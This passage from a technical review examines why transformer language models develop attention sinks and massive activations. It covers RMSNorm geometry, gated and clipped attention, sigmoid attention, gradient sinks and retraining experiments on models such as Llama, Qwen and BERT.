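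Li and colleagues attribute the effect to variance. The average of many different value vectors is close to their overall mean $\mu$, while the output for a token that attends only to itself is further away. In a second experiment, they replaced the attention output $o$ of the token at index 10 with $\mu + \lambda(o - \mu)$, which increased its distance from the mean by a factor $\lambda$. The token again became a sink. Multiplying $o$ itself by $\lambda$ did not have this effect, so making the vector longer is not enough. Their account also explains why repeated tokens can develop massive activations, since averaging identical vectors does not bring the result closer to the mean.

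Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, put more emphasis on length. They model each value vector as a shared part along a unit vector $u$ plus an individual part in a random direction. If every value vector has length 1 and cosine $\alpha$ with $u$, and the attention weights are $p_i$, then the squared length of the output $c$ is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

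The sum is 1 for the first token and smaller for any token that spreads its attention. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length falls from 0.87 for the first token to 0.82 for the second and 0.59 at index 64. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first two lengths are 1.04 and 1.03. The differences between the first two tokens are too small to explain why only the first triggers a spike, so the feed-forward block must respond mainly to direction.

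The trigger direction is harder to explain. In Peng and colleagues' model, averaging preserves the part that tokens share and shrinks only the part that differs from token to token. Yet the trigger direction is the same for almost the whole vocabulary. The fixed matrix must therefore map some property of nearly every unmixed token to this direction, and none of these studies fully explains what that property is.

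According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, periods and line breaks reach the trigger direction in a similar way. The embeddings of these tokens are nearly parallel to the vector of learned RMSNorm gains in the early layers, so their largest entries are multiplied by the largest gains and the normalized vectors are unusually long. As a result, many heads make each of these tokens attend mostly to itself, whatever comes before it. The token is then almost as isolated as the first token in the sequence, and the attention block processes it in almost the same way.

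### When the sink depends on a special token

Many models begin every text with a beginning-of-sequence token, so the sink could come from this token's learned embedding rather than from its position. Peng and colleagues removed the token and measured the sink ratio, defined here as the share of heads in which the first position receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Model | With the special token | Without it | With it, from the third layer on | Without it, from the third layer on |
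|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 1.9% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

In the Llama models, the special token matters only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, any first token works about as well. In Mistral-7B, the sink almost disappears without the special token. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. The first position is often outside this window, so a sink there is less useful.

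The vocabulary test covered only Llama and Qwen, so its result can't be generalized to all language models. The result for Mistral-7B may not extend to newer models from the same company, because Mao and colleagues found massive activations in Ministral-3-3B at the first token of random sequences that had no beginning-of-sequence token.

### What normalization does to a spike token

In a pre-norm model, attention never receives the huge values directly, because RMSNorm rescales the hidden state first. Take a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, two of which have the values 2,000 and 1,000, while all the others are 1. With gains of 1, RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square:

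$$\sqrt{\frac{2000^2 + 1000^2 + 4094 \times 1^2}{4096}} \approx 35.0$$

| Entry | Before RMSNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| First spike channel | 2,000 | 57.2 |
| Second spike channel | 1,000 | 28.6 |
| Each of the other 4,094 dimensions | 1 | 0.029 |

Without the two spikes, each ordinary entry would have remained 1. The spikes make these entries 35 times smaller, which removes nearly everything that distinguishes this token from other spike tokens. Suppose a second token has the same two spikes but unrelated signs in its other dimensions. The cosine similarity between the two hidden states is then about $5{,}000{,}000/5{,}004{,}094$, or 0.999, whereas without the spikes it would be close to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of different spike tokens varied before the block that writes the huge values and pointed in nearly the same direction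 after it.

Once the spikes outweigh the rest of the hidden state, making them larger changes the normalized vector very little. If they were 4,000 and 2,000, their normalized values would still be 57.2 and 28.6, and the ordinary entries would fall from 0.029 to 0.014.

The large spikes also limit how much later layers can change the direction of the hidden state. Peng and colleagues show that a small change $\delta$ to a hidden state with root mean square $r$ changes the normalized vector by about $\delta_\perp / r$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to the hidden state. They use this result to explain stability during training, but it also applies to what later blocks add to the hidden state. In the example, such a change has 1/35 of the effect it would have without the spikes. The normalized vector can therefore stay nearly the same through dozens of layers.

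Learned gains make the actual values less extreme. Li and colleagues measured the first token of Llama 2 7B after RMSNorm in the layer that follows the spike. Dimension 2533 has a small gain, so its magnitude was only 1.26, while the average over all dimensions was 0.0048. The spike still dominates the squared norm, contributing 1.58, while 4,095 entries of average size would together add only about 0.09.

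### From a constant key to a sink

The key of a token is its normalized hidden state multiplied by the key matrix $W^K$. This product is a weighted sum of the matrix's rows, and for a spike token only the rows of the spike channels have large weights. With $w_a$ and $w_b$ for the two rows in the example, the key is

$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx 57.2\, w_a + 28.6\, w_b$$

The rows are fixed after training, and the two weights hardly vary between texts, so the key is nearly constant before any rotary encoding. In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, the keys of spike tokens typically occupied only one or two dimensions of the head's key space.

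A constant key attracts strong attention only if its logit is higher than those of the other keys for most queries. This is the unary term from the earlier analysis of the softmax, in which the queries' shared direction favors the same key each time. Whether that direction favors the constant key depends on the head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared a head that has a sink with one that does not. In the head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lay closer to the sink key than to the other keys, while in the other head they were about equally far from both. The comparison relies on two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which can distort distances, so it is more an illustration than a proof.

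Li and colleagues measured this more directly in the layer after the spike in Llama 2 7B. For each head, they compared the sink key with the direction that the query matrix amplifies most. In heads where the two aligned closely, nearly all tokens had a positive dot product with the sink key. This supports the idea that the alignment is part of the learned weights, although a positive dot product does not show how much attention the sink receives.

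*SinkRouter* (2026) reports that the sink keys of first tokens are shorter than the keys of other tokens, and infers that their direction, not their length, explains the attention they get. But being short can also help a key get attention, because a key near zero has a logit near zero, while ordinary keys tend to have negative logits in most heads of the Llama models that Godey, Devoto and colleagues studied. This fits the pattern of slightly positive and negative logits that Sun, Chen and colleagues saw.

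The sink in such a head depends on its key pointing in a different direction from the ordinary keys. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes sink keys as nearly at right angles to the mean key. *ValueDiff* (2026) treats a negative cosine between the first key and the mean of the others as a sign of an outlier. In GPT-OSS-20B, this cosine was 0.66, so the first key resembles the others. It does not need to differ, because a learned term in the softmax takes the place of a sink token.

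With rotary encoding, the first token's key stays fixed, but each query rotates according to its position. A sink that depends on close alignment between query and key can therefore work over long distances only if the alignment lies mainly in the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions. A key close to zero avoids this problem because its logit stays near zero at any distance.

The sink's value vectors are also unusually short, typically 3 to 10 times shorter than the others in the same head (*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, 2026). Suppose the sink receives 90% of the attention weight and its value vector is a fifth of the usual length. The sink then contributes 0.18 of the usual length and all the other tokens together contribute at most 0.10, so the head adds little to the residual stream. The sink's contribution is nearly the same for every token, so Sun, Chen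 and colleagues describe it as a bias that the model has learned without a separate parameter for it.

### Is one layer responsible?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, agree that a feed-forward block creates the huge values, but they give a larger role to the RMSNorm just before it. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activations appear in layer 7. Before that layer, RMSNorm makes the first token's vector about as long as those of other tokens. In layer 7, RMSNorm makes the first token's vector much longer than the others because its large entries coincide with large gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies this vector. Examining the two parts separately, Shi and colleagues found that the feed-forward block mainly generates the massive activations, while the RMSNorm regulates their size.

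The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies divide the same calculation at different points. Sun, Canziani and colleagues absorb the RMSNorm gains into the weight matrices that follow, so a large gain appears in their analysis as large feed-forward weights.

A single layer is responsible in only some models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two blocks in different layers for Qwen2.5 7B. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that massive activations develop in more than one stage in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B.

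Sinks consistently appear in the layers after the massive activations, but Shi and colleagues also report an earlier one in Qwen3-4B, in the attention block of layer 7. That block runs before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activations, so they cannot have caused this sink. Shi and colleagues attribute it to a direction that the first token's hidden state already had.

### Does one dimension open the gate?

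Mao and colleagues challenge a different part of the mechanism, the assumption that SiLU hardly changes the gate projections. They tested it by comparing the projections at the first token before and after SiLU. If the assumption held exactly, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths | Gating dimension and its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
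| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310, positive |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717, positive |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894, positive |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2, negative |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626, negative |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395, negative |

They conclude that the assumption approximately holds only in LLaMA-2-7B. They propose instead that one dimension of the feed-forward block's input controls the spike. In one random sequence, dimension 894 of LLaMA-3.2-1B was 8.8 at the first token, where every other dimension was below 2 in magnitude. At the other four tokens, dimension 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0.

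Their derivation starts from an input in which one dimension $m$ has a very large positive value $x$. For each neuron, the gate projection is then approximately $x\,g_{im}$. SiLU keeps it if $g_{im}$ is positive and turns it into almost zero if $g_{im}$ is negative. With $D_i$ for the vector that neuron $i$ writes to the residual stream, the output is approximately

$$\text{FFN}(\tilde h) \approx x^2 \sum_{i:\; g_{im} > 0} g_{im}\,u_{im}\,D_i$$

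In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one neuron, number 1417, almost completely determines this sum and writes mainly to the spike channels. The other models have two or three such neurons, including neuron 7890 in LLaMA-2-7B, which Li and colleagues had also identified.

Much of the earlier account still holds, because the output still grows with the square of the input. If the trigger direction $s$ lies along a single coordinate axis, then $s \cdot \tilde h$ is the value in that dimension, and $\lambda_k (s \cdot \tilde h)^2$ becomes $\lambda_k x^2$. The test of the SiLU assumption is also stricter than the quadratic account requires, because it covers thousands of neurons, including many that may contribute nothing to the spike. If SiLU sets those to zero, the cosine falls, even though the approximation may hold for the one or two neurons that produce the spike. The new derivation does explain the sign in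 the table, because $\cos^2\theta$ is the same for a vector and its opposite, but SiLU suppresses one of them.

Mao and colleagues tested how dimension 894 influences the block by feeding the block random inputs and moving the largest value into that dimension. The output contained massive activations, but it did not when they moved the same value into dimension 0 or 1742. A large value in dimension 894 is therefore enough to produce massive activations.

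In their second experiment, they changed dimension 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences, then measured attention in the next layer. The first token normally received 89% of the attention on average. When they set the dimension to −7.5 or lower, the token's share fell to about 46%. Part of that remaining share is unavoidable because the first token always gives all its attention to itself. Even if every token in a ten-token sentence spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token's share would be 29%.

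But the sink remained at about 89% for every value from −2.5 upward. This range includes ordinary tokens' values, so the first token remains a sink even when its value in this dimension is ordinary. Only a strongly negative value weakens the sink. Other dimensions may also trigger the spike, or a much smaller spike may be enough for a sink. The experiment shows that dimension 894 can suppress the sink, but not that the sink normally depends on this dimension having a large value.

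### Compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect massive activations to another change in the middle layers, which they call compression. If we stack the hidden states of a text into a matrix $X$ with one row per token, the squared singular values of $X$ show how its total squared length divides among different directions. Compression means that one direction accounts for nearly all of this total, and it occurs in many models.

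A large first token makes this unavoidable. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state $x_0$, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value $\sigma_1^2$ is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length 1. Choosing the direction of $x_0$ for $v$ gives

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R} \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

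Here $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other hidden states align with $x_0$, in either direction. In the RMSNorm example, $M$ is about 5.0 million, and an ordinary token with 4,096 entries of size 1 has a squared length of 4,096. If $\alpha = 0$, a single direction has at least 92% of the total with 100 ordinary tokens, but the guaranteed share falls to 23% with 4,095. The strength of the compression therefore depends on the text's length as well as the spike's size.

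The bound also does not imply that the ordinary tokens become more similar to one another, because a single row with a very large norm can make a matrix highly compressed while the other rows remain as varied as before.

In six models with up to 8 billion parameters, run on 7,500 math problems, the first token's activations grew, the hidden states became compressed and sinks appeared at about the same depth. The growth in activations correlated strongly with entropy, the measure of compression (−0.9), and less strongly with the sink ratio (0.58). Within each model, the massive activations appeared at the same layer for every input, but the sink ratio varied with the prompt. The ratio can vary even if the sink key is constant, because the queries still depend on the text.

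Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these results to divide a model into three phases. Early layers mix information between tokens. From roughly 20% to 85% of the depth, sinks limit this mixing while the hidden states are compressed. The last layers refine the prediction. Massive activations are more firmly linked to the compression than to the sinks. When the researchers removed the feed-forward output that creates the first token's massive activations in Llama 3 8B, both the compression and the sinks disappeared. In Pythia-410M, removing the massive activations ended the compression, but the sinks remained.

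## Do outliers cause sharp attention, or does attention cause the outliers?

In a trained model, massive activations at the first token help turn it into an attention sink. During training, however, attention seems to be mainly what causes the massive activations. Softmax gives a head no easy way to add nothing except by attending to a sink, and massive activations then grow at the sink token. Neither strictly requires the other, since researchers have trained models with strong sinks and no massive activations, and others with massive activations and few sinks. Outlier dimensions, which are large for most tokens, seem to have a different cause, because they remain in models whose attention blocks need no sink.

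Altering a trained model shows what its computation depends on, but not why training produced that computation. To learn why, researchers change the design and train new models. This method is also limited, because training may produce the same behavior in another way. If sinks still form in a design without massive activations, sinks do not require them, but massive activations may still cause the sinks in ordinary models.

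### Heads that need to add nothing

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort proposed that attention causes the outliers. One head in the last layers of BERT-base gave almost all its weight to [SEP], periods and commas. These tokens had small value vectors, so the head's output was close to zero and barely changed the hidden states. On other inputs, the head gave part of its weight to ordinary tokens and so updated only some hidden states. Similarly, outliers in a Vision Transformer fell mostly on uninformative patches, such as background, and a head in the next layer put most of its weight on the same patches.

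One explanation is that attention causes the outliers. When a head has nothing useful to add for some token, its weights must still sum to one, so it can keep its output small only by putting nearly all the weight on a token with a small value vector. For the other weights to be almost zero, that token's logit has to be far above the rest. Normalization limits how large the input to the attention block can be, so the feed-forward block before it has to write a very large value to make the token stand out. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so training keeps pushing the logits apart and the outliers keep growing.

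The last step is weaker than it sounds. If the sink has attention weight $p$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to the sink's own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 when the weight is 0.9 and about 0.001 when it is 0.999. The derivative never reaches zero, but widening the logit gap by 4.7 between these two weights makes it about 90 times smaller. Also, once a huge value dominates a hidden state, normalization cancels nearly all further growth. The account therefore explains why a sink token needs a distinctive hidden state, but not why its values reach the thousands.

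### Clipped softmax and gated attention

If this explanation is right, a head that can add nothing by other means should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tested two such designs. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\cdot\text{softmax}(x) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\quad \gamma \le 0$$

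With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, every weight below $0.03/1.03$, or about 0.029, becomes exactly zero. Clipped weights pass back no gradient, so training stops pushing them down. A head also no longer needs a sink, because it can output exactly zero by attending equally to every token. In a text of 128 tokens, the length used for BERT in these experiments, equal attention gives each token a weight of about 0.008, which is below the cutoff.

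The second design, gated attention, multiplies the output of each head by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{sigmoid}\big(G(x)\big)\odot\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $G$ is a small learned function, in the simplest case one linear layer, that computes a separate gate for each head and token. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of its attention weights. In BERT-base, the gates increase the parameter count by less than 0.009%.

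The researchers trained each design twice for BERT-base, a 125-million-parameter version of OPT and a small Vision Transformer. They then converted the models to 8-bit arithmetic, which works badly with large outliers. The scores are perplexity (lower is better) for the two language models and accuracy for the image model.

| Model | Attention | Score | Largest activation | Score in 8-bit arithmetic |
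|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| Vision Transformer | Standard | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
| Vision Transformer | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
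| Vision Transformer | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

Both designs greatly reduced the largest activations in all three models. In BERT, the largest activation was still 741 when attention weights could be exactly one but not exactly zero, so the reduction depends on letting a head give tokens zero weight rather than letting it give one token all the weight.

Clipped softmax failed in OPT, where it made the model worse at both full precision and 8-bit. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation, but the causal mask may be responsible. The 20th token of a text can attend to only 20 tokens, so attention spread evenly gives each a weight of 0.05. Clipped softmax sets weights to zero only below a cutoff, and a cutoff suited to texts of 512 tokens is far below 0.05, so a head would still need a sink for the early tokens. A gate does not depend on the number of tokens, which would explain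 why it worked in OPT as well. Its benefit was less complete in the 1.3-billion-parameter version, where it lowered the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still far above the 12.2 at full precision.

The success of gates also casts doubt on the importance of exact zeros. A gate lets attention add almost nothing without a huge value anywhere in the residual stream, since a sigmoid falls below 0.001 when its input is about −7. This seems to be enough, even though a sigmoid never reaches zero and training should therefore keep pushing the gates just as it pushes the logits.

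### Weights that need not sum to one

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the role of softmax more directly by training many small language models that differed in one respect. They counted a head as having a sink if a token received more than 30% of the head's attention on average. With standard attention, 18.18% of heads had a sink at the first token.

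In one variant, each head had an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. This key became the sink in 73.34% of heads, the first token was no longer a sink in any head, and the massive activations disappeared. Adding a learned value vector without a key had almost no effect, and the first token was still a sink in 17.53% of heads.

They then gave the extra key a fixed, nonzero value vector. When this vector had a length of 20, only 1.51% of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 25.88% had gone back to using the first token. Massive activations also returned as the vector grew longer. This is strong evidence for the first step of Bondarenko and colleagues' explanation, because the researchers changed only the value vector, and the sink moved to a token whose value vector could be small.

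Another variant replaced softmax with a sigmoid of each logit, so the weights no longer had to sum to one. The share of heads with a sink fell to 0.44%, and the validation loss was slightly lower than with softmax (3.70 against 3.73). Dividing each row of sigmoid weights by its sum brought sinks back in 30.24% of heads. Both variants use the same function of the logits, so comparing them isolates the effect of making the weights sum to one. In models with one billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalized sigmoid lowered the share of heads with a sink from 45.11% to 2.46% and prevented massive activations, although the loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

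*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on an artificial task built around a trigger token, a softmax model can achieve a low loss only if every other position attends strongly to a sink. A trained single-layer softmax model behaved this way. A model with ReLU attention, which does not need a sink, reached similar accuracy with almost no attention on the first token. The theorem does not cover full language models, whose other layers might cancel an unwanted update.

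Shi and colleagues argue that attention sinks result from massive activations rather than from softmax. But their evidence concerns the order of events inside a trained model, where massive activations can produce the sink even if softmax is why training favors this arrangement. The sigmoid variants are harder to explain with their account, because the sink in those models depends on whether the attention weights sum to one. Shi and colleagues also found that completely removing the sink harmed their models, while moderately weakening it helped.

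### Gates in larger models

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. The best version multiplies every entry of a head's output $Y$ by its own gate, which the model computes from the normalized hidden state $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

They trained each version on 400 billion tokens. The activations in the table are the largest in each layer, averaged over the layers.

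| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each entry of the head output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On each head output as a whole | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the head output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
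| On the head output, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the head output, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The limited gate adds parameters and nonlinearity like the best version, but it cannot close, and attention to the first token stays almost as high with it as without a gate. So a gate replaces the sink by letting a head shut off its output. The gate must also do this separately for each head and input, since shared and fixed gates leave much of the sink in place.

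The gate on the value vectors reduces massive activations much more than it reduces sinks. It lowers the largest activation by 88%, yet the first token still receives 29.7% of the attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations. They also write that this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, but in their own measurements it fell by more than a third. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment. A gate halved the largest activation, from 74.9 to 36.2, while attention to the sink fell by 17%, which is within the variation between training runs.

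Instead of a gate, a model can have a learned extra term $e^b$ in the denominator of the softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the two are closely related, because the extra term multiplies every ordinary attention weight by the same sigmoid gate:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}} + e^b} = a_{ij}\;\sigma\!\left(\ln\sum_l e^{s_{il}} - b\right)$$

Suppose a token can attend to 1,000 tokens and all the logits are −5. Their exponentials add up to 6.7. If $b = 5$, the extra term is 148, and the gate is $6.7/(6.7 + 148)$, or about 0.04. This almost switches the head off, with no need for a sink token. Although $b$ is the same for every input, the gate depends on the query because the logits do.

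Both designs are now in released models, with gates in Qwen3-Next and learned sinks in GPT-OSS. Neither model has massive activations, and the training experiments make it likely that these changes to attention are the reason. Both models still have outlier dimensions, so those do not arise only because heads lack a way to add nothing.

### A route through the gradients

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, offer a reason for the enormous size of massive activations. Training passes gradients backward through the same connections that carry values forward. If $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

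$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

Suppose each of 2,048 tokens gives half its attention to the first token. The first token's value vector receives gradients with a total weight of about 1,024. The other tokens share the remaining attention, so their value vectors receive a total weight of about 0.5 each. How much larger the first token's gradient is depends on how much the individual gradients cancel.

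Chen, Lin and Yao measured gradients at the normalized input to the attention blocks of six models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average over the next 31 tokens. They call this a gradient sink.

Massive activations can reduce this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. In the backward pass, RMSNorm divides the gradient by roughly the root mean square of the hidden state. This factor was 35 in the earlier example with spikes of 2,000 and 1,000. Normalization largely removes the size of the spikes from the attention block's input, but their size still affects training. In the researchers' own models, attention amplified gradients most at the first token, but RMSNorm also shrank them most there, so the total gradient in the residual stream usually changed little.

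To test whether gradients cause the massive activations, the researchers trained models with a modification called V-scale, which shrinks short value vectors:

$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\; v$$

The change affects sink tokens most because their value vectors are short. If $\|v\|^2$ is a tenth of $C$, for example, only 9% to 26% of the gradient gets through, depending on the gradient's direction. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale reduced the typical gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The massive activations became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained about as strong.

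V-scale also changes the values that the model computes, so it alone cannot prove that gradients are responsible. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model that used the original value vectors to compute its outputs and V-scale only for the gradients. This model also had smaller massive activations and substantial sinks. This is the clearest evidence that a sink can cause massive activations through training, because the model computes its outputs with the same formula as an ordinary Transformer. The evidence comes only from small Llama-type models, and Chen and colleagues do not rule out that the data, the optimizer or the numerical precision also contribute.

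One proposal is that massive activations regulate the gradient, but this does not explain how they arise, since training reduces the loss, not the size of the gradients. The geometry of RMSNorm may explain it. RMSNorm ignores the length of a hidden state, so the gradient that passes back through it is perpendicular to the hidden state. Adding a perpendicular step to a vector always makes it longer. A large gradient would therefore lengthen the hidden state quickly, and the growth would slow as the longer hidden state reduced the gradient. This argument is only suggestive, because training updates the weights and does not change hidden states directly.

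The gradient account also makes the effect of gates harder to interpret. A gate that multiplies a head's output by 0.1 also multiplies the gradient flowing back to the value vectors by 0.1. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gates in Pythia-410M reduced both the massive activations and the gradient at the first token. A gate may therefore prevent massive activations because no sink forms, because less gradient reaches the first token, or both. The second explanation fits the gate on the value vectors better, because that gate removed most of the massive activations while leaving much of the sink. V-scale, which weakens gradients in much the same way, had a similar effect.

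### Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments. They trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training with one change at a time. The sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
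| GeLU instead of SwiGLU in the feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra RMSNorm on the output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate per channel, computed from the hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
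| Gate per head, computed from the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate per channel, the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| 32 heads with 8 entries instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads with 8 entries | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 16 heads with 256 entries | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Training loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
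| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The last row shows that training the same design for twice as long raised the sink ratio by 17 percentage points and halved the largest activation, which helps in judging the other differences. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give one result per design, so only large differences are informative.

Several designs have sinks without large spikes. DynamicTanh applies the function $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$ to each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one dimension cannot shrink the others as it does with RMSNorm. With DynamicTanh, the largest activation fell to 153, but 61.0% of heads had a sink. An extra RMSNorm on the output of each block, which limits what the block can add to the residual stream, also reduced the spikes but left the sink ratio almost unchanged. Large spikes are therefore only one of several ways that sinks can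 arise, and the researchers did not identify how sinks form in the DynamicTanh model.

The opposite happened when the training loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096. The sink ratio fell to 13.0%, while the largest activation grew tenfold, to 38,470. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help models predict tokens from nearby context, since a head can ignore distant tokens by attending to the first one. Models trained only on late positions, where much more context is available, would need this less.

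The result is hard to reconcile with the gradient account, in which fewer sinks should lead to smaller spikes. How sinks were counted may partly explain this. The standard sink ratio, which Gu, Pang and colleagues introduced, averages attention over a short stretch at the start of a text, typically 64 tokens. If the ratio was computed over the same stretch here, it covered only positions for which the model had never learned to make predictions, and it could miss sinks that form later in the text. Measuring attention from positions beyond 1,024 would show whether it did.

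As head size increased from 8 to 128 entries, the sink ratio and the largest activation both rose at every step, with the sink ratio going from 4.1% to 46.0%. The pattern was similar when the researchers kept the total at 4,096 entries and divided it into fewer, larger heads, which suggests that the attention blocks' total capacity was not the main cause. They suggest that a larger head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys. This explanation fits the role of the key's direction in trained models, although they did not measure the directions in these experiments.

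Gating experiments in a different model confirm the findings of Qiu, Wang and colleagues. Gates that depend on the hidden state nearly eliminated both phenomena, but the sink ratio was still 42.2% with a gate that was the same for every input and 41.1% with a gate that depended only on the token's position.

### Incidental or essential?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks occur together incidentally, because of common design choices. Either can disappear without making the model worse at predicting text. Qiu, Huang and colleagues hold in their 2026 study that outliers working together with normalization are essential for training. Qiu repeats this position in a talk abstract, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*.

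Their hypothesis, outlier-driven rescaling, is that outliers rescale everything else. A sink takes up attention weight and so reduces the contribution of the other tokens. An outlier dimension increases the root mean square and so reduces the other dimensions after RMSNorm. In both cases, the outlier contributes little, because the sink's value vector is short and the RMSNorm gain of the outlier dimension is small. In one of their models, dimension 304 was large for all tokens, and its gain was as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1.

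Suppose an outlier dimension accounts for a share $r^2$ of the squared length of a hidden state. If the normalization gain is close to zero for that dimension and 1 for the others, the normalized vector is about $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times its usual length, or 0.45 times for a share of 80%. The model could therefore control the size of the next block's input by varying the outlier from token to token.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens:

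| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations clipped at 100 | – | Training failed |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and a learned scale before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and a gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
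| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention and gated DynamicTanh | 53 | 1.969 |
| Linear attention | 510 | 1.933 |

Clipping at 100 made training fail in the ordinary model, so that design depends on large values. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. These results suggest that a model needs some way to rescale its vectors, but not that it needs outliers to do so. This is compatible with the conclusion of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Their designs without massive activations may rescale in other ways, such as through the extra RMSNorm on each block's output or, in the DynamicTanh model, through sinks.

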